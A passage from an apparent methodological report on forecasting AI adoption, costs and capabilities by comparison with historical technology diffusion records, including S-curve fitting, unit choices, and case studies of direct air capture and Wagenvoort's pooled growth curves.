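| Property | p-values across the tests | Result |
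|---|---|---|
| How well the S-curve fits | 0.39 to 0.64 | No significant difference |
| Growth constant k | 0.25 to 0.99 | No significant difference |
| Midpoint, in years after the first observation | 0.002 to 0.008 | Earlier for shares |

A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were the same. Wagenvoort concludes that he can analyse the groups together, and attributes the earlier midpoints to missing data. Share-based records contain fewer observations at very low levels of adoption, so their first observation comes later in the life of the technology.

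The result supports pooling shares and levels when the curves are complete. It doesn't justify converting an unfinished level series into a share, because every series in the test was already close to its ceiling. With only 42 and 78 series, the tests could also miss a moderate difference. The two groups also contain different technologies, since all four household technologies are measured as shares but only 8 of the 30 industrial ones are.

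The choice between shares and levels can also change what is being forecast. If the world's total energy use grows by 2 percent a year and a fuel keeps a constant share, use of that fuel also grows by 2 percent a year. A forecaster of AI would face the same choice between the share of office tasks that people do with AI and the number of office tasks that they do with it.

### Time from 10 to 90 percent

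A logistic curve reaches the share s of its ceiling at

t(s) = t₀ − (1/k) × ln(1/s − 1)

Subtracting the time for 10 percent from the time for 90 percent gives

time from 10 to 90 percent = ln(81) / k ≈ 4.39 / k

A technology with k = 0.5 takes 8.8 years to grow from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. This conversion removes the unit, the ceiling and the calendar date, and leaves one number for speed. The median of 27.5 years that Greene and colleagues found in HATCH corresponds to a k of 0.16.

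The formula does not contain the ceiling, L, and k is much easier to estimate early than L. The time from 10 to 90 percent is therefore a better basis than share of saturation for comparing a young technology with old ones. But the formula assumes a symmetrical curve. Wagenvoort finds that technologies typically approach their ceilings more slowly than they left zero, and he prefers an asymmetric S-curve. On that curve, the time is about 5.9/k, so when k is 0.5, the same early growth gives 11.7 years instead of 8.8.

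Early estimates of k are also less reliable for real technologies than for simulated ones. When Wagenvoort tested forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its ceiling, his typical estimate of k was about a quarter below the one from the complete record. An error of that size makes the forecast time from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling a third longer.

The time a technology takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling leaves out the period before 10 percent, which can last for decades. It also doesn't reflect how high the ceiling was, so a technology that went from 1 to 9 percent of households in ten years counts as just as fast as one that went from 10 to 90 percent in the same time.

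### Yearly improvement rates

For costs and performance, the usual common unit is the average percentage change per year:

r = (y_T / y_0)^(1/T) − 1

Here y_0 is the first value, y_T the last, and T the number of years between them. Changing the unit doesn't affect r, because converting metres to feet, for example, multiplies both values by the same factor, which cancels in the division. Using one rate for the whole period assumes that progress was roughly exponential.

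The growth rate depends on the power to which the researcher raises the quantity. If a measure grows tenfold in a decade, its square grows a hundredfold.

| Version of the measure | Value after ten years, starting from 1 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 3.2 | +12.2% |
| The measure itself | 10 | +25.9% |
| Square | 100 | +58.5% |
| Inverse | 0.1 | −20.6% |

All four rows describe the same progress, and often there is no natural reason to prefer one of them. On a chip of fixed size, the total number of transistors is the square of the number along one edge. Triulzi and Magee record yearly growth of 44 percent in transistors per chip and 39 percent in calculations per second. If chips stayed the same size, the 44 percent would be only 20 percent along an edge. Transistor counts therefore appear to grow faster than computing speed when measured per chip, but about half as fast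 when measured along an edge.

Speed has a natural scale when the user wants more calculations, but the forecaster still has to choose between calculations per second and seconds per calculation. A 39 percent yearly rise in calculations per second equals a 28 percent yearly fall in seconds per calculation. Logarithms solve this problem by giving the two changes the same size with opposite signs. The choice between a measure and its square still matters, because squaring a measure doubles its logarithmic rate.

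Test scores are harder to put in common units. A program that goes from 50 to 60 percent correct has raised its score by 20 percent and cut its errors by 20 percent. If it goes from 90 to 95 percent, it has raised its score by less than 6 percent but halved its errors. The yearly rate of improvement thus depends heavily on whether the forecaster counts right or wrong answers. Some scores also have an arbitrary zero. A chess rating that rises from 2,000 to 2,100 grows by 5 percent, but if the rating system had started 1,000 points lower, the same 100-point gain would be 10 percent. Improvement in ratings of this kind can be meaningfully measured in points per year but not in percent per year.

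The choice of scale matters a great deal for a composite, because the weights depend on which donors match the target's early growth. A target that improves by 25.9 percent a year matches donors that improved at that rate, but if the forecaster squares the target's values, it matches donors that improved by 58.5 percent a year. When the scale of an AI measure is arbitrary, the forecaster can in effect choose which technologies the forecast is based on.

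The best way to compare technologies is to measure the target and the donors on one scale that has a practical meaning, such as the number of tasks a system completes per dollar. Some comparisons also stay the same when a measure is raised to a power. If the logarithmic rate of improvement doubles from one decade to the next, it also doubles for the square of the measure, so researchers can compare accelerations across technologies. They can also compare the ratio of the average yearly logarithmic change to its volatility, since squaring the measure doubles both. This helps to explain why Farmer and Lafond could pool forecast errors for beer and memory chips after dividing them by each technology's volatility.

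### Years of earlier progress

AI Impacts measures the size of a jump as the number of years it would have taken at the past rate of progress. That number is the gain divided by the past rate, so the technology's original unit cancels.

If the earlier trend is exponential, a jump measured in years of progress is also the same size for any positive power of the measure. Suppose a measure has been growing tenfold per decade and then grows tenfold in a single year. The jump equals ten years of progress, or nine after subtracting the year that passed. The square of the measure had been growing a hundredfold per decade and grows a hundredfold in that year, so the answer is again nine. The yearly growth rate does depend on the power, which gives years of progress an advantage for measures with no natural scale.

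With a linear trend, squaring a measure can change how many years ahead of the trend a jump is. Suppose a measure rises by 1 a year from 1 to 10, and then reaches 20 a year later. The jump is nine years ahead of the trend. The square of the measure rises from 1 to 100 over the same nine years, or 11 a year on average, and then jumps by 300, which is about 26 years ahead.

Converting an advance into years of progress at the earlier rate assumes that this rate was stable and well above zero. A year of progress is a different amount for each technology, so the result shows how surprising an advance was to people following the trend, not how much it changed what they could do.

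### Choosing year zero

After converting the values, a forecaster still has to decide which year of one technology corresponds to which year of another. One option is to count from invention, which historians can usually date, though they may disagree. But Comin and Mestieri's average adoption lags for ships and for the internet differ by about a century, so a composite aligned by invention would largely reflect differences in how long adoption took to begin.

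HATCH records the year of first sale, which excludes the time a technology spent in laboratories. Even so, products with similar growth can take very different times to get going. In the Bass model, as Langrené and colleagues show, sales peak at

t* = (ln q − ln p) / (p + q)

years after launch, where p measures independent adoption and q measures imitation. Suppose two products both have q = 0.4, but p is 0.03 for one and 0.003 for the other. They take about 9 and 11 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of their eventual buyers, which is a small difference. But sales of the product with fewer independent buyers peak 12 years after launch, and sales of the other peak after 6. Aligned by launch date, they look much less alike than they are.

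Measuring from the date when one percent of the population has adopted removes most of this early delay. The forecaster should use one percent of a fixed population, such as all households, because using one percent of the ceiling requires estimating L again. Halving the estimate of L moves the one-percent date earlier by ln(2)/k, or 1.4 years when k is 0.5. A harder problem is that many records begin after adoption has passed one percent. Measuring from the first observation instead would be a mistake, because Wagenvoort's test shows that share-based series start later in the technology's life, so they would appear to reach their midpoints sooner.

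Once the target is past its earliest stage, the forecaster can also align technologies by level of adoption. If 20 percent of adults use AI, year zero for each donor can be the year when 20 percent of adults used that technology. The forecaster then matches donors to AI on the years before that and bases the forecast on the donors' later records. The donors must have the same kind of adopter as AI, but the forecaster doesn't need to know a ceiling or an invention date.

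### What misalignment does to an average

A composite of donors that grow at different times rises more slowly than the donors themselves, just as a world total rises more slowly when countries are at different stages of adoption. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two donors that follow logistic curves with k = 0.5 and the same ceiling, with midpoints in year 0 and year 20. Each donor takes 8.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, but the composite takes longer.

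The average reaches 10 percent when the earlier donor is at 20 percent and the later one has hardly started, which is ln(4)/0.5, or 2.8 years, before year 0. It reaches 90 percent when the earlier donor has finished and the later one is at 80 percent, which is 2.8 years after year 20. The composite therefore takes about 25.5 years to go from 10 to 90 percent, nearly three times as long as either donor.

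The average also has the wrong shape, rising only from 46 to 54 percent between year 5 and year 15, a plateau that neither technology had. Shifting the later donor by 20 years before averaging restores the 8.8 years. This error is easy to miss in a pool of fifty technologies with scattered dates, because the plateaus blur into a plausible, smooth, slow curve.

Wagenvoort shows a related effect with 120 simulated technologies whose growth starts out nearly exponential. Their speeds and midpoints differ, so at any moment some are taking off while others are levelling off. When he pooled their growth rates as if they followed the Gompertz curve, the growth rate seemed to decline steadily from the start, as that curve implies, although none of the technologies followed it. Noise made the distortion worse. He suggests this helps explain why published studies disagree about which S-curve fits best.

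To compare the shapes of real curves, he gives each technology its own clock:

normalised time = k × (t − t₀)

Logistic curves all coincide when their values are divided by their ceilings and time is measured from each curve's midpoint in units of 1/k, where k is the growth rate. This rescaling is useful for studying shape, but it removes speed and height, which are most of what a forecaster wants to know. Converting the common curve back into a forecast for AI requires AI's own k, midpoint and ceiling, and of these only k can be estimated with any reliability from early data.

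### Matching the conversion to the question

| Forecasting question | Suitable conversion | What the forecaster needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which countries will use AI most? | Log of use per person, less the average for that technology and year | The same countries in every year |
| When will a country reach today's American level of AI use? | Years behind the United States | An American record that covers that level and is still rising |
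| How many people will use AI in the next few years? | Share of a fixed population, aligned at AI's present level | Donors that count the same kind of adopter |
| Where will AI use level off? | Final share of a fixed population reached by completed donors | A pool that includes technologies that stalled |
| How long will the main phase of adoption last? | Time from 10 to 90 percent | An estimate of k and an assumption about the curve's shape |
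| How fast will cost or performance improve? | Yearly rate, in logarithms | The same scale for AI and the donors |
| Would a particular advance be unusual? | Years of earlier progress | A long, stable earlier trend |

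## Which measurements of AI can be set beside these records?

Few AI statistics use a unit that also appears in a historical dataset, and most of these series began after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A yearly series that starts in 2023 has only four points by late 2026. The longer AI series mostly measure things that nobody recorded for earlier technologies.

### Adoption

The best-known count of AI use is ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI announced 100 million in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025, so the number roughly tripled each year. The series resembles CHAT's counts of mobile subscriptions, but it covers only one product. If people switched to Google's Gemini, it would fall even while AI use kept growing. OpenAI also chooses when to publish a figure, and a person with two accounts can count twice.

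The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey provides an extensive measure of AI use, the share of firms that use it. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. It then broadened the question to cover use in any business function, so a bakery that writes its advertisements with a chatbot now clearly counts. Under the old question, the share rose from 3.7 percent in autumn 2023 to 9.7 percent in August 2025. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reports that the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months under the new question.

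These figures imply growth of about 65 percent a year on the old question and 35 percent on the new one. Joining the two series gives almost 90 percent a year from 2023 to 2026, faster than either part, because the change of question looks like a burst of adoption. Comin and Hobijn could adjust early Danish shipping figures because both definitions had a value for 1831. Without a similar overlap, a forecaster should treat the Census figures as two short series.

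Surveys of workers give higher figures. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites a Gallup survey in which 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, up from about 20 percent in 2023. That 40 percent includes anyone who used it at least a few times a year. Only 19 percent used it a few times a week, and 8 percent used it daily. A forecaster who aligns older technologies with AI at its present level of use could therefore start them at 8, 19 or 40 percent, depending on the frequency of use chosen.

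Historical series rarely have this problem, because they usually count ownership. A household with a telephone is counted however often it makes calls. The closest match for the worker surveys is the share of people who use the internet, which the International Telecommunication Union defines as those who have used it within the past three months. That is still a stricter test than use a few times a year.

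Appel and colleagues, who work for the AI developer Anthropic, argue that AI's speed of adoption is unprecedented. They compare it with electricity, which took over 30 years to reach farm households after cities had it, the personal computer, which took 20 years from 1981 to reach most American homes, and the internet, which took about five years to reach the level AI reached in two. Only the internet comparison uses similar units, because the first two count households and AI surveys count people. The starting dates also favour AI, because its adoption is counted from the release of a finished product that ran on devices people already had, while anyone who wanted electricity had to wait for a power line. Services that also spread over existing devices, such as social media, would be better analogues, but the historical datasets contain very few of them.

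To compare countries, Appel and colleagues divide each country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population. Claude is Anthropic's chatbot. The ratio is 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Like Comin and Hobijn's measure of use relative to the average country, it cannot show how fast total use is growing. It also reflects Claude's popularity in each country, not just the country's use of AI.

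None of these series would meet Wagenvoort's ten-observation minimum if each year counted as one observation. The Census Bureau's fortnightly figures would meet it if each reading counted, since there have been dozens since 2023. More frequent readings help to estimate the current growth rate, but three years of data contain little information about the ceiling.

### A Gompertz curve fitted to language models

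Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, compared the spread of language models with that of mobile phones, fixed broadband, electric vehicles and personal computers. They fitted a Gompertz curve to each:

L(t) = A·e^(−B·e^(−C·t))

In the fitted curve, A is the ceiling, B sets the horizontal position, and C sets the speed. For language models, B was 0.927 and C was 1.31, and the curve accounted for 87 percent of the variation. The paper calls this "hyper-growth" because language models lacked the slow early phase of the other technologies.

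Occhini and colleagues' AI series counts the speakers of languages that chat models cover, not the people who use the models. For each point between 2020 and 2024, they listed the languages covered by at least one chat model and added up the speakers of each. Someone who speaks three covered languages counts three times, and someone who has never heard of ChatGPT counts if it works in their language. The nearest historical equivalent would be the number of people living within range of a mobile phone mast. The first chat model in English adds more than a billion speakers at once, so the figure rises in very large steps and a fast start was to be expected.

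The fitted constants are also hard to compare with those of other technologies. Occhini and colleagues rescaled time so that each record has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If the AI record has five yearly values, one unit of rescaled time is 1.4 years. In a record of 30 yearly values it is 8.7 years, so the same value of C would mean growth six times as fast for the shorter record. B also depends on the period the record spans. With B = 0.927, coverage in the middle of the AI record was already 40 percent of the fitted ceiling. A record of mobile phones that began with the first handsets would be much lower on its curve at the midpoint and so have a higher B.

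Occhini and colleagues do not state how many observations the AI fit uses. If it uses five yearly values, there are only two more data points than constants, so a good fit would mean little. They compiled the coverage from eight chat systems, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, which were both released in 2025, after the series ends, so it is unclear how they dated the earlier coverage. The fit is reasonable evidence that companies made chat models available in the largest languages very quickly, but it can't support an estimate of how many people will use them or when use will level off.

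### Cost per token and cost per task

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages a bit less than a word. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures how quickly the price per token falls for models that reach a given benchmark score. In its data, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. By March 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 68 percent and cost $2. The price fell 30-fold in about 15 months, or 14-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and several score levels, Epoch's estimates range from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Epoch cautions that the fastest falls are recent and may not last.

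The price of a token is only part of what a user pays for a result:

price per task = price per token × tokens per task

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. If the price per token falls to a tenth and the model uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

A record of price per token can also show AI getting more expensive while the same result gets much cheaper. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to reach 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, according to Epoch AI. Eight months earlier, o4-mini had needed 43 million for the same score. The cost of the run fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell more than eightfold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled.

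Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the cost of a whole benchmark run by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, excluding any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3-fold a year for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold for competition mathematics. For SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it comes from 13 data points and its 90 percent interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so the cost could have risen.

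Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both findings can be true because the first is for a fixed score and the second is for the record score. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which prices fall tenfold but one more percentage point takes a hundred times as much computation, so the record costs ten times as much as before. The historical cost series are not a good match for this rising cost, because they follow an ordinary product rather than the most advanced one on sale.

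The rate of price decline also depends on which score the researcher holds fixed. Prices fell about 31-fold a year for models in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, and 1.7-fold a year for those in the lowest. The record of a commodity such as polyester fibre has no obvious equivalent.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the whole market instead of the cheapest models. He combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale estimated from benchmark scores, then calculated how the price per token changed at constant capability. This is a hedonic index, a method economists have long used for computers. From January 2025 to July 2026 the price fell by 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. When Zhu followed each model's own price, the fall was only 7 percent a year, because companies seldom cut the price of an existing model and instead release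 a better one at a similar price.

| AI measure | Yearly change | Nearest series in Farmer and Lafond's data |
|---|---|---|
| Price per token at GPT-4's level on science questions (Epoch AI) | −97.5% | None; the fastest, DNA sequencing, fell 57% |
| Cost of a run at a fixed GPQA Diamond score (Gundlach and colleagues) | −81% | None |
| Price per token at constant capability, whole market (Zhu) | −40% | Transistors, −39% |
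| Price per token of the same models over time (Zhu) | −7% | The median of the slower group, −7% |

The choice of measure can place AI beside transistors, beside ordinary chemicals, or so far beyond every technology in the pool that no composite of them can match it. Some of the gap between measures arises because they cover different periods. Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

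Cost per task at a fixed score is the closest of these to a historical cost series because, like the cost of a kilowatt-hour of electricity, it keeps the function constant. The price of a token is more like the price of a litre of petrol, which is a poor guide to the cost of a journey when engines change. But historical series usually describe the typical product on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues track the cheapest way to reach a score. Zhu's index covers the market better but uses a less suitable unit, the token.

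Zhu also tried to calculate a market-wide price per task, but his estimates of its change ranged from a rise to a fall, and every interval included zero. He had only one measurement of the tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all earlier months. Another Epoch study, by Emberson and Roodman, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Zhu could not check the estimate because his data include only 14 of the 87 models behind it.

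All of these figures are prices, like many of the historical ones. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate technical progress by using only open-weight models, which any company can run, so competition should keep their prices near cost. After allowing for cheaper hardware, they found that better algorithms and software reduced the cost about threefold a year. Even that series covers only 19 months, which is too short for Farmer and Lafond's error formula because it needs at least four yearly changes.

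### Performance

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold a year for leading models since 2010. Operations have a true zero, so the growth rate is the same in any unit, and the series is long by the standards of AI. But compute is an input, and a model trained with ten times as much isn't ten times as good, just as a ship of ten times the tonnage isn't ten times as useful. In AI Impacts' terms, compute is a feature, like ship size, and the group found most of its jumps in features. Companies have stopped publishing training compute for many leading models, so the recent values are outside estimates.

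METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Minutes have a true zero, so a doubling time is meaningful, but its value depends on the period. The horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, a 3.6-fold increase a year, and every 89 days since 2024, a 17-fold increase a year.

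In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, cutting recent values by up to 20 percent. That sets the series back about a month if the horizon doubles every 89 days, which matters much less than the choice of period. A bigger problem is that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, as it warned in May 2026 in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, so the series can't show whether progress has since sped up or slowed down. No historical dataset uses a similar unit, though endurance records, such as the longest flight without landing, are perhaps the nearest.

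The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 at 125.8, GPT-5 at 150 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Like a chess rating, the index has an arbitrary zero, so only points per year are meaningful. Epoch estimates that scores have risen 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

Even points per year rely on equal steps meaning the same thing along the whole scale, and that assumption can be fragile. Zhu built his own capability scale, which ranks models much as Epoch's does. He found signs that newer models might have seen some of the test questions in training, so he removed the six affected benchmarks. The order of the models hardly changed, but the price difference associated with a given step in capability fell by about half in his simplest calculation. He did not run this test on Epoch's index, but a claim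 that progress on that index has accelerated also depends on the distances between models, not just their order.

Better benchmark scores also partly reflect higher spending on each answer, much as the records in power transmission partly reflected more expensive lines. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress on GPQA Diamond among cost-efficient models was about half as fast when they held the cost of running the benchmark constant.

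### Jumps

A forecaster needs a series with a long, stable trend to express an AI advance in years of earlier progress. Prices at constant capability do not have one. Half of the total fall in Zhu's index happened in two months of 2025, and starting the calculation one month later lowers the yearly rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.43 in logarithms.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is steadier, but its rate of increase changed in 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 and came out about 13 months later. Epoch estimated from data up to December 2025 that the index was rising by 15 points a year, which would put Astra less than a month ahead of the trend. Epoch also found that progress was about half as fast before April 2024, and at that rate Astra was about a year ahead. For METR's time horizon, a ten-year discontinuity would be a 400,000-fold increase at the 196-day doubling time.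 After the March 2026 correction, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and such a jump from there would mean a task of more than 2,000 working years.

Image recognition has a longer record. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu, based on about a decade of models, that the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet halves every nine months, with a 95 percent interval of 4 to 25 months. A new method that cut the compute needed to a tenth would equal 2.5 years of progress at the central estimate, and anywhere from 1.1 to 6.9 years across the interval.

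The result can vary even more if researchers define efficiency differently. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also cites an estimate that algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, changes whose benefit does not depend on the scale of training account for a factor of only about 2.6. A tenfold gain equals about three years of progress at the overall rate, but about 26 years at the rate for gains that do not depend on scale, so by the second measure it would count as a substantial discontinuity in AI Impacts' terms.

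The ImageNet series therefore comes closest to providing an earlier rate, and it resembles Grace's records of working programs. But it covers one narrow task that is no longer at the forefront of AI.

### Comparability of the AI series

| AI series | Nearest historical unit | Length | Known breaks and limits | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | Mobile subscriptions | Since 2023, at irregular dates | One product; OpenAI chooses the dates | Poor as a measure of AI adoption |
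| Census Bureau, share of firms | Share of farmers planting hybrid corn | Since 2023, fortnightly | Broader question from November 2025 | Good unit, but two short series and few donors |
| Gallup, share of employees | Share of people using the internet | Since 2023 | Result depends on how often counts as use | Good if the donor has a similar definition |
| Speakers of covered languages (Occhini and colleagues) | People within range of a network | 2020–2024 | Counts some people several times | Measures availability, not adoption |
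| Price per token at a fixed score (Epoch AI) | Price of an input, such as fuel | Since 2021 | Rate varies from 9-fold to 900-fold a year | Weak |
| Cost per run at a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | Cost per unit of a product with a constant function | April 2024 – November 2025 | Small samples; rate depends on the score | Closest cost unit, far too short |
| Price per token at constant capability (Zhu) | Quality-adjusted computer prices | January 2025 – July 2026 | Change of data source in August 2026; depends on the capability scale | Fair, but too short |
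| Compute for a fixed ImageNet score | Grace's records of algorithms | About a decade | Wide interval; one narrow task | Best available for sizing jumps |
| Training compute | Ship size | Since 2010 | Recent values are estimates | Sound growth rate, but an input |
| METR time horizon | Endurance records | Since 2019 | Revisions in January and March 2026; unreliable above 16 hours | Sound growth rate, no close donor |
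| Epoch Capabilities Index | Chess ratings | Since 2023 | Values change slightly between editions; uncertain spacing | Points per year only |

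## What have forecasts of young technologies got from such records?

Plans to limit global warming rely on some technologies that barely exist yet, so climate researchers have had to forecast them from the histories of other technologies. Some researchers pick a few analogues by judgement, while others pool as many histories as they can find.

### Direct air capture: analogues chosen by judgement

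Direct air capture plants use chemicals to take carbon dioxide out of the air, and companies can then store the gas underground. In *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage in a 1.5°C climate future*, Edwards, Thomas and colleagues (2024) asked how fast this technology might grow. According to La Follette School of Public Affairs' *New research shows how important a new climate technology could be*, the group, which included Gregory Nemet of the HATCH project, looked for past technologies with "strategic similarities" to direct air capture. They combined the growth of these analogues with early data on direct air capture, including start-ups' announcements, plans and existing capacity, to produce a range of pathways to 2100.

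They then put the pathways into the Global Change Analysis Model (GCAM), an integrated assessment model that simulates the economy, energy system and climate together. In every run, policy had to limit end-of-century warming to 1.5°C.

The forecasts depend heavily on the analogue chosen. If direct air capture grows like solar panels, it could remove up to 4.9 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by mid-century, about an eighth of current global emissions. If it grows like natural gas pipelines, it would remove 0.2 billion tonnes, or about half a percent. Because the temperature target is fixed, less removal means that emissions must fall further. The abstract of *Modeling direct air carbon capture and storage in a 1.5 °C climate* reports that electricity generation from fossil fuels without carbon capture is 44 percent lower in 2050 with slow-growing analogues than with fast-growing ones.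 By the end of the century, remaining emissions are up to 43 percent lower in transport and up to 34 percent lower in industry. A government that plans for growth like that of solar panels but gets growth like that of pipelines would therefore have too many fossil-fuel power stations.

Solar is a debatable analogue. In another abstract of the study, which is on the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's website and seems to describe an earlier version, Edwards and colleagues call solar a "less similar" analogue that might represent an emergency programme. Their faster plausible analogues, such as wind power and nickel mining, lead to several billion tonnes a year only by the end of the century, while railways and gas pipelines never lead to one billion. The published abstract uses solar as its example of a fast-growing analogue and bases its most optimistic figure on it, without mentioning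 that it is less similar.

Zurbriggen, Brazzola and colleagues (2026), in *Short-term action is key for gigaton-scale Direct Air Capture by 2050*, chose three analogues for direct air capture and gave engineering reasons for them. Plants that use liquid solvents resemble ammonia factories. Plants that use solid materials are more like wind turbines, because manufacturers can mass-produce them in modules. Liquefied natural gas served as the pessimistic case. The team ran a logistic model 1,000 times for each analogue, drawing the growth rate, the capacity in 2030 and the eventual demand at random from a range. They then repeated the runs assuming strong policy support, with ten times the capacity in 2030, investors who look further ahead and a guaranteed minimum demand.

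| Analogue | Average growth rate per year | Median capacity in 2050, million tonnes a year | Median with strong policy support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LNG | 3.8% | 20 | 180 |
| Ammonia | 11% | 70 | 600 |
| Wind power | 20% | 250 | 1,600 |

Most of this comes from compound growth. The average assumed capacity in 2030 is 8.8 million tonnes a year. After twenty years of growth at the three rates, it reaches 19, 71 and 337 million tonnes, and the ceiling on demand makes much difference only in the wind case. This also explains why policies that act on long-term demand have little effect in the model. Under the ammonia analogue, they raise the 2050 median by 1 to 5 percent, whereas a tenfold increase in 2030 capacity raises it about sevenfold.

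The starting value therefore matters as much as the analogue, and it is uncertain. Plants captured only about 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, so reaching 8.8 million by 2030 requires capacity to roughly triple every year. Zurbriggen and colleagues based the 2030 figure on a database of existing, unfinished and announced plants, and used a range to allow for cancellations. But announcements are an unreliable guide. In *Demonstration and upscaling*, a chapter of the third *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report, Nemet, Edwards and colleagues (2026) estimate that only 59 percent of the carbon removal demonstration projects due to start in 2025 were operating or under construction by early 2026.

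Zurbriggen and colleagues chose the three analogues partly to cover a wide range of growth rates, and they describe the exercise as a "what-if" experiment. The spread therefore reflects their choice, and it would be a mistake to treat the three outcomes as equally likely. Averaging them would not help much either, because the result depends on the method. With equal weights, the average of the medians is 113 million tonnes, most of which comes from the wind power case, while averaging their logarithms gives 70 million, close to the ammonia case.

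### Growth rates as a plausibility check

The *State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* report uses HATCH differently, to check whether a target is plausible. In the *Chapter 3 Technical Annex*, Nemet, Edwards and colleagues (2026) fitted a logistic curve to each technology's global series, or to the sum of the available countries if there was none. They divided each curve by its fitted ceiling and plotted the first 25 years after the technology went on sale. They also calculated a compound annual growth rate for each series.

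Carbon removal companies and industry groups have announced targets that add up to 5.29 billion tonnes a year of new capacity by 2050, excluding conventional methods such as planting forests. The chapter concludes that the growth required to meet long-term goals of this kind has precedents but is at the high end of past examples. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *Carbon removal will need to grow faster than solar power* (2026), the report puts current removal at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year, of which new technologies provide 0.1 percent. Going from 2.2 million tonnes to 5.29 billion in 25 years would take growth of about 37 percent a year, nearly twice the rate in the wind analogue.

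The compound growth rate depends on how long a series continues after growth has stopped. A technology that grew by 30 percent a year for 20 years and stayed level for the next 40 has an average rate of only 9 percent. If the rates cover whole records, they make a young technology's required growth look more exceptional than it is. A fairer comparison would use the same number of years after commercialisation for every technology.

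*Feasible deployment of carbon capture and storage* avoids this problem by comparing technologies in their fastest phase of growth. It uses nuclear, wind and solar power as analogues because government policy drove all three, and divides their largest yearly additions by total electricity supply. For carbon capture, the divisor is the emissions that plants could capture plus the carbon removed from the air. In most of the scenarios, carbon capture grows faster at its peak than nuclear power did. The paper states its rule for choosing analogues, so other researchers can dispute it, but three technologies are too few to show how often growth that fast occurs.

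### Solar and wind: 120 pooled curves

Wagenvoort did not pick analogues for solar and wind power. He used all 120 curves that passed his filters, and every one counted equally. In his preferred model, growth slows as a technology approaches its ceiling L:

yearly growth rate = k × (1 − (Y/L)^β)

Here Y is current use, k is the initial growth rate and β sets the shape of the curve. When β is 1, the curve is logistic. Wagenvoort found that β = 2/3 fitted the 120 technologies best. After he adjusted for each technology's speed, timing and ceiling, this curve explained 93 percent of their variation. He also used the 120 curves to estimate how strongly one year's random shock carries over into the next.

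The forecasting method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a range of values that the forecaster considers plausible before looking at the data, and updates it with the technology's own record to obtain a posterior. The steps are:

1. Divide the record by its latest value, so that the ceiling becomes a multiple of current use.
2. Set broad priors for the ceiling, timing, initial growth rate and size of the random shocks, using the same rules for every technology.
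3. Draw a million combinations of these values, favouring those that fit the record, and keep 10,000 of them.
4. Use each combination to simulate a possible future, including new random shocks. The spread of the 10,000 paths is the forecast.
5. Widen the spread to correct for overconfidence in earlier tests.

The 120 curves therefore supply the shape of the path and the size of the typical error, while the speed and the ceiling come directly from the prior and the technology's own record. Similarly, in Farmer and Lafond's cost forecast for solar modules, other technologies affected the range but not the median. A weighted composite, by contrast, takes its future growth from the donors.

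### How well calibrated were the forecasts?

Forecasts are well calibrated if outcomes given a 90 percent chance happen about 90 percent of the time. Wagenvoort tested calibration by cutting off each of the 120 records when the technology had reached 5, 10, 25 or 50 percent of its ceiling and forecasting the rest. At the 5 percent stage, his preferred model's forecasts were slightly better calibrated than those of the logistic curve and much better calibrated than those of the Gompertz curve, which were too low and far too confident.

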